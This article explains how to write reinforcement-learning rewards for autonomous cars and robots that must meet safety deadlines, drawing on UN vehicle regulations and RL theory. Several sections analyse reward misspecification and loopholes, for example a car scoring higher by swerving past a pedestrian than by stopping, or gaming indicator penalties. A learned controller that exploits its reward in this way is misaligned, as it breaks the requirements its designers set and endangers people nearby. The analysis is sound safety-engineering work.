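# Specifying rewards for safety-critical robots and autonomous vehicles that must meet timing requirements

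## Timing requirements and how a learned controller gets its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. Engineers write a formula that awards points, called rewards, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as many as possible. Some of the robots and vehicles trained this way work near people, and many of their safety requirements concern time. A car, for example, has to brake before a deadline, keep its indicator on for long enough, and get back to a safe distance soon after losing it. Specifying a reward for such a machine means writing the formula so that high-scoring behaviour also meets those requirements. Much of the difficulty arises because the usual kind of reward scores one instant at a time, while a timing requirement covers a stretch of time.

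### From reward to behaviour

A learned controller runs in a loop. At each control step, which often lasts between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds, it receives a description of the situation, called the state. For a car, the state might include its speed, its lane position, and the distances and speeds of nearby traffic. The controller then picks an action, such as a steering angle and a braking level, and the world moves to the next state. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. Sensors rarely capture the whole state, so the policy usually acts on partial observations.

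After every step a reward function returns a number. A crude driving reward might pay 0.2 points per metre travelled and take away 100 for a collision. The training algorithm runs the policy over and over, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network so that the return, the sum of rewards over a run, rises on average. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

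G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The exponent on γ is the number of steps, so the weight of a future penalty depends on the control rate. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty two seconds ahead keeps about 82% of its weight. At fifty steps a second with the same γ, it keeps only 37%. Raising the control rate to get smoother control therefore also reduces the weight of a future penalty for stopping late.

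Most of the theory makes the Markov assumption, which is that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. Rewards are usually Markov too, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Such a reward can express a speed limit, because one speedometer reading shows whether the vehicle is speeding. It cannot express a requirement that the indicator has been on for three seconds unless the state includes a timer.

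As of 2026, makers of four-legged and humanoid robots routinely train walking and balance controllers with rewards in simulation. Practice varies more for road vehicles, where developers often train a driving model to imitate recorded human driving and then refine it with reinforcement learning. Some vehicles now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task from perception to decision. Japan asked a UN working group in October 2026 to consider how vehicle rules should treat these systems. A summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists limited visibility into the model's decisions among the concerns. An end-to-end system has no separate planning module into which an engineer could write a deadline by hand, so meeting deadlines depends more on the training objective.

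### Four kinds of timing requirement

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a good source of real figures. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The figures here come from the 2023 text. A later supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises, further restricts the roads on which the system may change lanes.

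A response deadline requires one event to follow another within a stated time. When the lane-keeping system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". Within 4 seconds of the demand's start, the system must escalate it and, unless the car is stationary, include a warning the driver can feel. If the car stops during the handover, the hazard lights must come on within 5 seconds.

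A minimum duration requires a condition to hold without interruption for at least a stated time. A driver who does not react to the request gets at least 10 seconds before the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. A severe failure of the car or the system lifts that restriction. The sentence says "earliest 10 s" but gives no latest time, so a system that waited a full minute would still comply. For events known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, another paragraph makes up for this by requiring the request to come early enough for the car to stop before the event, even if the driver never responds.

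A maximum duration, by contrast, limits how long a condition may last. For example, when the system judges the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and it must issue a transition demand once the warning has run for 15 seconds. In logic, a maximum duration is a deadline for the condition to end. Engineers still have reason to treat it separately from other deadlines, because it requires watching a state that persists, with no single event to react to.

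The last kind, a recovery interval, is the time allowed for restoring a condition after a disturbance, and here the official text is vaguest. If another car cuts in and leaves too little room, the lane-keeping system must readjust its distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking unless an emergency makes it necessary. The regulation gives no time limit in seconds for this, though it is exact about the distance itself, at least at lower speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which for passenger cars rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 metres. The recovery is harder to handle than the time gap. Although the gap is expressed in seconds, it specifies a distance that can be checked from a single snapshot of the road, so an ordinary Markov reward can handle it.

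For industrial robots, ISO 13855, the international standard on placing light curtains and similar safeguards around machinery, converts a stopping time into a distance. It assumes that a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 metres per second, multiplies that speed by the total time from the sensor's trigger to the end of the dangerous movement, and adds an allowance that depends on the type of safeguard. If a robot stops half a second after the sensor triggers, its light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. Once the curtain is installed, its distance sets the longest stopping time allowed. A newly trained policy that swings the arm faster, and so takes longer to stop, can exceed that limit even though the timing rules haven't changed.

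Vehicle regulation may be moving away from fixed figures. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. United Nations (2026) notified governments of one of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, after a six-month notice period, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It may also replace the older UN Regulation No. 157 for some systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from the older regulation if they already have approval under the new rules.

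According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new regulation relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). Manufacturers will presumably have to choose and defend more of the numbers themselves.

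Even a deadline with a precise number of seconds is no use as a training objective if its starting event is disputed. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they argued that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins, and proposed that an advance notice to the driver should not count as the start. Another amendment would require the car to fall back to a safe condition if the driver is still not suitably engaged when the handover time runs out.

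Most research so far has focused on simpler rules. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys work that states driving rules in mathematical languages. It gives timed examples, such as slowing to a complete stop within 5 seconds, but most of the papers it covers deal only with rules of the form "this must never happen", such as avoiding collisions or staying on the road. The survey also warns that the field calls any rule of that form a "safety specification", whether or not danger is involved. "Always stay in lane" counts as one, although changing lanes is often right.

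### Three examples

Three simplified requirements will serve as test cases from here on. Each has a complication that a reward designer would have to resolve.

**Example A: stop within 2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian.** This response deadline also limits the car's speed. Under the lane-keeping regulation, a braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. Braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within 2 seconds only from 36 km/h or less. From 50 km/h it would need almost 7 m/s², or more if the brakes take time to respond. No policy can meet the deadline from a high enough speed, whatever its reward, so example A effectively requires the car to drive slowly wherever pedestrians might appear. A car that meets the deadline can still hit someone. Braking from 36 km/h, it travels 10 metres before it stops, so it would hit a pedestrian standing 8 metres ahead. The United Nations text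 instead regulates the outcome, requiring the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h.

**Example B** requires the car to keep its indicator on for at least 3 seconds before moving sideways. At ten control steps a second, this minimum duration means thirty consecutive steps with the light on, and switching it off for one step resets the count to zero. The lane-keeping regulation applies the 3-second figure to lane changes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, while national traffic rules set the interval between switching on the indicator and crossing the line for ordinary lane changes. In a lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system must aim not to make a car approaching from behind brake too hard. If the indicator has been on for 3.0 seconds before the car crosses the lane marking, and certain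 other conditions hold, the calculation may count the other driver's braking from the start of the manoeuvre. Otherwise it must allow a delay of 0.4 or 1.4 seconds.

Example B is also stricter than the regulation because it counts to the first sideways movement, while the regulation counts its 3.0 seconds to the line crossing. One of those other conditions is that the car has already been drifting towards the line for at least a second, so an indicator that came on exactly 3.0 seconds before the crossing would have preceded the sideways movement by at most 2 seconds.

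**Example C** requires the car to restore the safe distance within a set time after another car cuts in. The regulation gives no figure for this recovery interval, so the designer has to find one. If both cars are travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap is 11.7 metres short of the minimum for that speed. Widening it at a gentle 2 metres per second takes about six seconds, plus a little more for slowing down and speeding up. A limit of three seconds would push the policy towards the harsh braking that the regulation requires it to avoid, and a limit of thirty would let it follow dangerously close for half a minute. The designer must also decide whether a second cut-in restarts the timer. A later section turns this example into a formula.

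### When the reward is at fault

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward favours and what its designers require. It is a property of the reward alone, so designers can look for it before training. They can compute the returns of two traces (time-stamped records of runs), one that meets the requirement and one that breaks it. If the trace that breaks the requirement has the higher return, the reward is misspecified.

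Suppose a designer awards a car 0.2 points per metre travelled and deducts 10 points, once, if it is still moving 2 seconds after it detects a pedestrian. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian takes 8 seconds to cross. Stopping to wait gives up roughly 80 metres of progress, worth 16 points, while swerving around the pedestrian without slowing loses only 10. Over a run of fixed length, ignoring discounting, the car therefore scores about 6 points more by breaking the rule. A better training algorithm would make the problem worse because it would find the swerve more reliably.

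A controller can also fail when its reward is sound, because training did not produce a policy that optimizes it well. The simulation may have contained few pedestrians at dusk, or the network may have stopped improving while its policy was still mediocre. Some policies score well throughout training and fail only in traffic unlike any they were trained on. The same exercise with traces helps distinguish these failures from a misspecified reward. If the designer can produce a compliant trace that scores higher than the policy's own behavior, and no rule-breaking trace scores higher than the compliant one, the reward is probably sound and the training needs to be improved. Raising the penalty in that case may only make the car overly cautious.

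Late sensing and slow computation are a third source of missed deadlines. A policy may order full braking at the first step after a pedestrian appears in its input, but if the perception software took 0.6 seconds to confirm that the shape was a person, a car at 36 km/h has already travelled 6 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of automated driving, covers perception separately from the formalising of traffic law and discusses objects that sensors miss because of poor visibility or a blocked view. A reward cannot supply information that the policy did not have, but it can help indirectly by rewarding the policy for slowing down where the view is poor.

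How much of this delay counts against the controller depends on when the time limit starts. In Example A it starts at detection, so a slow sensor can never cause a violation, because the two seconds begin only when the car notices the pedestrian. The lane-keeping regulation avoids this in its rule on collisions with cars that cut in. The system must avoid the crash if the other car's sideways movement was visible at least 0.72 seconds before that car was clearly inside the lane, and if enough time remains before impact. When the other car is 10 metres per second slower, enough time means more than about 1.2 seconds. The time the system takes to notice the other car comes out of that allowance.

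## Why a single reward number does not secure a deadline

A policy that misses a deadline can earn a higher reward than one that meets it, even with perfect sensors and a training algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring policy. This can happen in several ways, and fixing one usually leaves the others.

### No record of elapsed time

Example B requires the car to indicate for 3 seconds before it moves sideways. One second after the indicator comes on, the state might consist of the car's speed (90 km/h), its position in the lane (the middle), its indicator status (on), and the position of the nearest car (40 metres behind). Two seconds later, these values might all be unchanged. A Markov reward must then be the same for moving sideways at either moment, although only the later move complies with the rule.

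Rewards that use only this snapshot fail in predictable ways. If the designer penalises the car for moving sideways with the indicator off, the car can avoid the penalty by switching it on just one step before moving. If the designer instead gives 0.1 points for every step with the indicator on, the car earns the most by never switching it off. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, thirty steps of indicating earn about 2.6 points, while indicating forever earns 10.

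A policy that acts on the same snapshot cannot count thirty steps either. At best, it can move sideways at each step with some small probability. To wait at least thirty steps in 95% of lane changes, it would need a probability of about 0.0017 per step, and its average wait would then be nearly a minute.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the problem to a game with two states. The player starts in the first state and scores nothing by staying there and 1 point by jumping to the second. The player cannot leave the second state and loses a point at every step there. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last one. A policy that cannot observe the remaining time cannot do this, so its best option is never to jump.

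### A finite price for being late

Suppose the state now includes the time since detection, so the reward can single out late steps. In Example A, a car travelling at 36 km/h has 2 seconds to stop for a pedestrian. For simplicity, it can brake in only two ways. Soft braking, at about 4.2 m/s², stops it after 2.4 seconds and loses 1 point for discomfort. Hard braking, at about 5.6 m/s², stops it after 1.8 seconds and loses 4 points for discomfort. The designer also deducts 0.5 points for every control step after the deadline in which the car is still moving. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

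| Control rate | Late steps when braking softly | Total cost, soft braking | Total cost, hard braking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps a second | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 | Soft, and late |
| 20 steps a second | 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | Hard, and on time |

Both rows have the same car, road and rule. Whether the best policy complies with the rule depends on a software setting that an engineer might change for unrelated reasons.

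Setting the penalty per second and multiplying it by the step length removes this dependence, but doesn't by itself make the car stop in time. A penalty of 0.5 points at ten steps a second amounts to 5 points per second. At that rate, soft braking loses 3 points whatever the control rate, so the car always stops late. Hard braking becomes the better choice only above 7.5 points per second. Even then, a car with finer control of its brakes might stop after 2.1 seconds, losing 0.75 points for lateness but avoiding a larger penalty for discomfort.

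A fixed penalty for any overrun, however small, closes that loophole if it exceeds the most the car can gain by being late. In this example, 4 points would be enough. In a full driving reward, the designer must also count the gains from every other term, which can be large. The 10-point penalty in the earlier swerving example failed because driving on was worth 16 points.

Control rates vary widely. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) notes that the standard simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, use steps from 0.008 to 0.05 seconds long. A per-step penalty moved from the task with the longest step to the one with the shortest would become about six times as large per second. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) compared control rates on a simulated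 reaching task and rescaled parts of the reward by the simulator's time step to keep its terms in balance.

Engineers also have good reasons to change the decision rate. According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), frequent decisions limit the harm any one bad decision can do but make it harder to work out which decision earned a reward. Slow sensors or mechanical parts may also rule out a high rate. In the paper's experiments, most of the controllers compared performed noticeably worse at about 8 decisions a second than at about 31.

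Finding a workable penalty by trial and error is also difficult. *TARC* (2025) describes robots that learn how long to hold each action, with a penalty c for every new decision. On a four-legged robot, values of c up to 0.001 had no useful effect. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the robot made decisions much less often and performed just as well, but from 0.05 upwards its performance collapsed. On a small radio-controlled car, the same range of penalties made almost no difference. A lateness penalty could have a similarly narrow useful range that differs between machines, although the penalty in *TARC* was unrelated to deadlines.

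Finding penalty weights that work gets harder as requirements are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced a policy that complied. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that complied and also did the task well, and with all three, none of the 343 did. Seven values make a coarse grid, so a good combination may exist between them, but testing each guess would take a full training run.

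### Rare misses and averages

Training maximizes the expected return, which is an average over everything that might happen. Suppose that soft braking is quick enough on a dry road but too slow on a wet patch, which the car cannot detect in advance. Soft braking still saves 3 points each time. If a miss costs P points and happens with probability p, soft braking has the higher expected return whenever

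p × P < 3, which means p < 3/P.

A penalty of 300 points therefore permits any miss probability below 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require a penalty of 3 million points. Penalties that large are awkward in training. The simulator may never produce such a rare miss, and if it does, a single one can swamp everything else the algorithm has learned from that batch of runs.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a similar example about risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. Ordinary training favors the second policy because its average is higher. Economists represent the designer's preference with a utility function in which each extra point adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot in general reproduce such a function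 applied to the whole return.

Regulators and engineers often want a deadline miss rate below some limit, such as at most one in a thousand, with no credit for doing better. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that averaging scores over runs cannot always express such a threshold, even if the score can depend on the entire run. Any score that favours on-time runs still rewards a higher share of them after the policy has met the threshold. The car would keep giving up comfort for more punctuality than required, or fall short of the threshold if the score rewarded punctuality too little.

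### Discounting

With γ = 0.99, a penalty 2 seconds ahead keeps 37% of its weight at 50 control steps a second, but only 13% at 100. Suppose the designer uses a lump-sum penalty of 10 points, and treat the 3 points saved by soft braking as immediate. At 50 steps a second, the penalty is worth 3.7 points when the car starts to brake, so the car brakes hard. At 100 steps a second, it is worth only 1.3 points, so the car brakes softly and stops late.

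This effect is the opposite of the one in the table, where the higher control rate increased the penalty for lateness. Doubling the rate may therefore make a deadline stricter or laxer, depending on whether the penalty is per step or a lump sum.

The usual remedy is to fix the discount per second and derive the value per step from it. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, sets a discount of 0.25 per second, which works out at about 0.95 for each 40-millisecond step. In a study of simulated walking, *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), the experimenters used

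γ = 1 − Δt/τ,

where Δt is the length of a step and τ is a time constant, which they set at 2 seconds. With this formula, a penalty 2 seconds away keeps about 36% of its weight at 20 steps a second and about 33% at 3 steps a second.

Even consistent discounting can greatly reduce the weight of a future penalty. With a discount factor of 0.25 per second, a lump-sum penalty 2 seconds ahead keeps only about 6% of its weight, so it would have to exceed 48 points to outweigh a saving of 3 points.

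Rescaling the discount can also make training worse, and the discount that trains best can give a missed deadline almost no weight. Farrahi and Mahmood tested rescaling with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on the reaching task. Performance fell when they rescaled the discount for steps shorter than the original 16 milliseconds, possibly because the learning signal became noisier. They therefore recommend rescaling only for longer steps. Under that rule, γ stays at 0.99 when the step shrinks to 4 milliseconds, and a penalty 2 seconds away falls from 28% of its full weight to less than 1%.

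*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (Tallec et al., 2019) reports that Q-learning, another common family of algorithms, performed worse as time steps got shorter, even with a suitably adjusted discount. These algorithms learn by comparing the long-run value of different actions, and an action that lasts a few milliseconds changes that value very little.

The discount factor γ can affect whether the optimal policy meets the timing requirement. In the test task of *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), changing γ changed which policy was optimal and had little effect on the speed of learning. Setting γ to 1 removes discounting but brings back the problem of elapsed time. When Pardo and colleagues trained PPO without discounting on simulated tasks with a time limit, the versions that could not observe the remaining time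 often diverged, meaning that learning broke down.

### What the theorems establish

A careful designer can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing better numbers, but there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs.

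One of their examples translates into a robot that shuttles between two doors for ever and must sound its horn at exactly one of them. The designer doesn't mind which. Let u be the total that the robot gains over a run by sounding the horn at door 1 instead of staying silent there, and let v be the same for door 2. Compared with silence at both doors, the four possible policies score:

- silent at both: 0
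- horn at door 1 only: u
- horn at door 2 only: v
- horn at both: u + v

The two acceptable policies should tie for first place, so u must equal v, and both must be greater than 0 to beat silence. But then u + v is larger than either, so the robot does best by sounding the horn at both doors. The designer can prevent this only by setting both values to zero or below, and then silence is at least as good as the intended behaviour.

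The reward fails because it adds up separate contributions, while the right action at one door depends on what the robot does at the other. In another of their examples, which is closer to a minimum duration, a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward ranks the four one-direction policies above all the others, because the robot's position doesn't include its previous direction of travel.

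Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The algorithm is of limited use for a car because it needs a finite list of states and exact knowledge of how actions change them. They also prove a result that matters when training for varied conditions: a task can be expressible in each of several environments, say on a dry road and on a wet one, even if no single reward works in all of them.

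The theorems prove that some tasks are inexpressible, but not that any particular deadline is among them. They also set a demanding standard, since the reward must get a whole set or ranking of policies right. Making just one compliant policy optimal is much easier. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can do this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy that waits three seconds meets that condition only if the state includes a timer. For a policy that qualifies, one such reward gives 1 point whenever the car does what the policy would do. However, the designer must already have the policy, which leaves little to learn.

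The demanding standard, that a reward must rank all policies correctly, is also reasonable, because training in robotics rarely reaches the best possible policy and the reward must therefore rank the mediocre ones well too. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single reward can combine several objectives at all by this standard, a weighted sum of them will do it. Neither "be on time first, and only then be comfortable" nor "be as comfortable as possible while missing at most 1% of deadlines" is a weighted sum, so outside trivial cases, no Markov reward ranks all policies in either of these ways.

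This is consistent with the braking example, where a penalty above 3 points secures compliance if soft braking always misses the deadline. But when misses are probabilistic, for any finite penalty, some policies that occasionally miss the deadline still score higher than a policy that never does.

Formal languages also have gaps. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, pair by pair, and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to train on. One of the 17 is linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "the car never enters the junction before the light turns green". Each formula is either true or false of a run. A formula for the deadline in Example A therefore scores a stop after 1.8 seconds as 1 and stops after 2.1 and 6 seconds both as 0, whereas a reward can easily rank all three.

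The logic expresses absolute requirements better than a reward does. A car that misses one deadline in a million and drives forever is certain to miss one eventually, so it violates "never miss a deadline", while a car that never misses satisfies it. With an ordinary discounted reward, the two cars have almost identical returns. Subramani and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because a tiny change in a policy can produce only a tiny change in its discounted return.

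Their comparison covers only time that advances in whole steps and policies that choose actions based on the current state. In that setting, they treat signal temporal logic, a related language with explicit time intervals, as equivalent to linear temporal logic. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a language with real-valued time helps specify deadlines.

### Adding a clock to the state

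The obvious way to handle elapsed time is to add it to the state. In Example B, this means a counter that rises by one at each step while the indicator is on, stops at thirty, and resets to zero when the indicator goes off. A reward that penalizes any sideways movement while the counter is below thirty is then a Markov reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues mention in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that a richer state also resolves another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the machine never reaches.

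If the reward depends on the counter, the policy should receive the counter as an input too. Otherwise, the policy gets different scores for situations that look identical and learns something close to their average. When Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the policy's input on standard simulated control tasks, PPO learned better and more reliably on many of them.

A policy with a clock can also learn to take risks when time is short. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of advancing one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. Only reaching the exit earns a point. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is more likely to reach the exit, and the policy learned to switch between the two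 options according to the time and distance left. This is the right behavior for this reward, because a collision carries no penalty beyond the lost point. On a real road, a designer who adds a deadline and a clock must make sure that the penalty for a collision outweighs the penalty for being late.

A fixed penalty for missing a deadline also does nothing to discourage further delay once the deadline has passed. If a car must stop within 2 seconds and is still moving after that, taking another four seconds does not increase the penalty. Adding a penalty for each second of lateness to the fixed one makes the total smaller the sooner the car stops.

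Real requirements may also need several timers at once. If three pedestrians appear at different moments, Example A needs three timers and a rule for assigning them. The number of states grows with every timer, though it stays finite in discrete time if each timer stops at the largest time value in the requirement. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) builds such timers into the training process. This approach belongs with the later discussion of automata.

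The clock only lets the reward depend on elapsed time. Even a perfectly timed penalty is finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it and lead the policy to miss the deadline. The penalty is also still averaged and discounted.

### Replacing the price with a budget

Constrained training does away with the fixed price. The designer keeps one reward R for the task, defines a separate cost C for violations, and sets a budget d:

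maximize the expected return from R, subject to the expected total of C being at most d.

Most methods turn this back into a single score with an adjustable price λ, called a multiplier:

score = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected cost. While the policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm raises λ. When the policy is within budget, λ falls, though never below zero. The designer no longer has to guess how many points a miss is worth.

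In the video-game experiments, Roy, Girgis and colleagues made the budgets easy to interpret by using costs of 1 or 0, so that each budget is a share of time steps. They also gave all the steps in a batch equal weight when checking the budget, so discounting does not affect the comparison. With a single requirement, the method reliably produced policies that met it and completed the task.

With five requirements, the character met them all but stopped trying to reach its goal. The experimenters solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that it reach the goal in 99% of runs, and tying that requirement's multiplier to the main reward. They also tested an impossible requirement, never touching the ground. Its multiplier grew without limit until learning collapsed, and they had to cap the multiplier's influence. Example A could produce the same failure, because no car can stop within 2 seconds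 from a high enough speed.

The share of time steps that are late is a poor measure of missed deadlines. Suppose the car may be late in at most 1% of its control steps. In a ten-minute drive at ten steps a second, that allows 60 late steps, or 6 seconds. Soft braking overruns the deadline by 0.4 seconds, so the car could miss the deadline for fifteen pedestrians and stay within the limit. A better constraint would count each missed deadline once, which requires the state to include a clock.

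A limit on missed deadlines can also lead to random behaviour. In the example with two braking options, soft braking is always late. If the car may miss 1% of its deadlines, the most comfortable policy brakes softly for one pedestrian in a hundred, chosen at random. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. Below 3 points per miss the car always brakes softly, above 3 it always brakes hard, and at exactly 3 every mixture scores the same, including one that is always late.

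Szepesvári made the general argument in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). In a small simulation where the policy adapted quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other. When Szepesvári reversed the speeds, the policy settled on the right mixture. According to the post, nearly all the learning papers that update the two at different speeds update the policy faster.

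The same post warns that randomization is hard to defend in autonomous driving, where people will want an explanation for what the car did. A manufacturer would struggle to justify a late stop by saying that the policy randomly stops late for one pedestrian in a hundred. A policy without randomness avoids this difficulty, but even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

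Constraints can express some requirements that a single reward cannot. In the horn example, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) counts each use of the horn as +1 on one scale and −1 on another, and sets a minimum total for each. With γ = 0.9, permanent silence totals 0 on the first scale, constant use totals 10, and the two acceptable policies total about 5. A minimum of 2 on the first scale excludes silence, and a minimum of −8 on the second excludes constant use, so only the acceptable pair remains. Miura also proved that several rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. The construction may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and a realistic machine has an enormous number of those.

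A budget's most serious safety weakness is that it limits only the average miss rate across training situations. If 2% of pedestrians appear at dusk, a car can miss the deadline for half of them, meet it for everyone else, and still miss only 1% overall. The designer can set a separate budget for dusk, but only if they anticipate the problem. A budget of zero would allow no misses in any situation, but a finite number of simulated runs can't confirm that the true miss rate is zero. Ruling out a miss in every run requires something outside the reward, such as a check that blocks unsafe actions while the car is driving.

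## Checking a hand-written driving reward for errors

A designer can find many faults in a driving reward by examining it before training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) proposed eight checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 published papers. They studied ten of the papers closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. Few of the rewards did well on the checks.

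### Eight checks

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a driving style that usually helps, in place of points for outcomes | 13 of 19 rewards had such terms, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Two runs that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but at which driving still scores higher than staying parked | 9 of 9 were too lenient |
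| Loopholes | Bad habits in the trained policy that raise its score | One mild case, none blatant |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained car behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the full reward, discount factor, step length or conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 papers |

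Knox and colleagues treat the last three as warnings and the rest as faults. Deciding whether attributes are missing takes the most judgement, because there is no agreement on what a driving reward must contain. Knox and colleagues used their own list of eight attributes, which includes collisions, obeying the law and passenger experience.

Shaping gives the training algorithm earlier feedback by rewarding behaviour that tends to go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. It can easily backfire: one of the surveyed rewards penalised having the indicator on, so a car trained with it would lose points for doing what Example B requires. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

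For the preference check, the designer compares the returns of two traces. Knox and colleagues used a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, progress earns 1 point per metre. By Knox and colleagues' reading, the worst possible collision damage subtracts only 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway therefore earns about 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

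### How many kilometres make up for a crash

Only two rewards passed the preference check, and both turned out to be very tolerant of crashes. One of them, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing a junction, takes away 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gives 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. Without discounting, the possible outcomes score:

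- crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked until time runs out: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Suppose that the car can either stay parked or set off with a probability p of getting across. The two options score the same when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Each safe crossing covers 20 metres and each crash about 10, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 110 metres per crash.

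Human drivers in the United States cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). In San Francisco, where driving is harder, the figure may be as low as 24,800 km. Comparing by distance is somewhat harsh, because 20 metres at a junction is more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary driving, but a driver who crashed at every sixth junction would still be unacceptable. The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 2.2 million to match even the San Francisco figure.

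The other reward that passed, from LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine. It breaks even at about one kilometre per crash. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes. The paper's appendix misprints one intermediate return, but the one-kilometre figure follows from the reward formula.

The time limit also affects the result. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for junctions where something blocks the car's view. Staying parked then loses 3 points, and if the other numbers stay the same, driving scores the same with one crash about every 47 metres. This time limit, which was probably set for reasons unrelated to risk, means the car can crash more than twice as often in the more dangerous version of the task before staying parked scores better.

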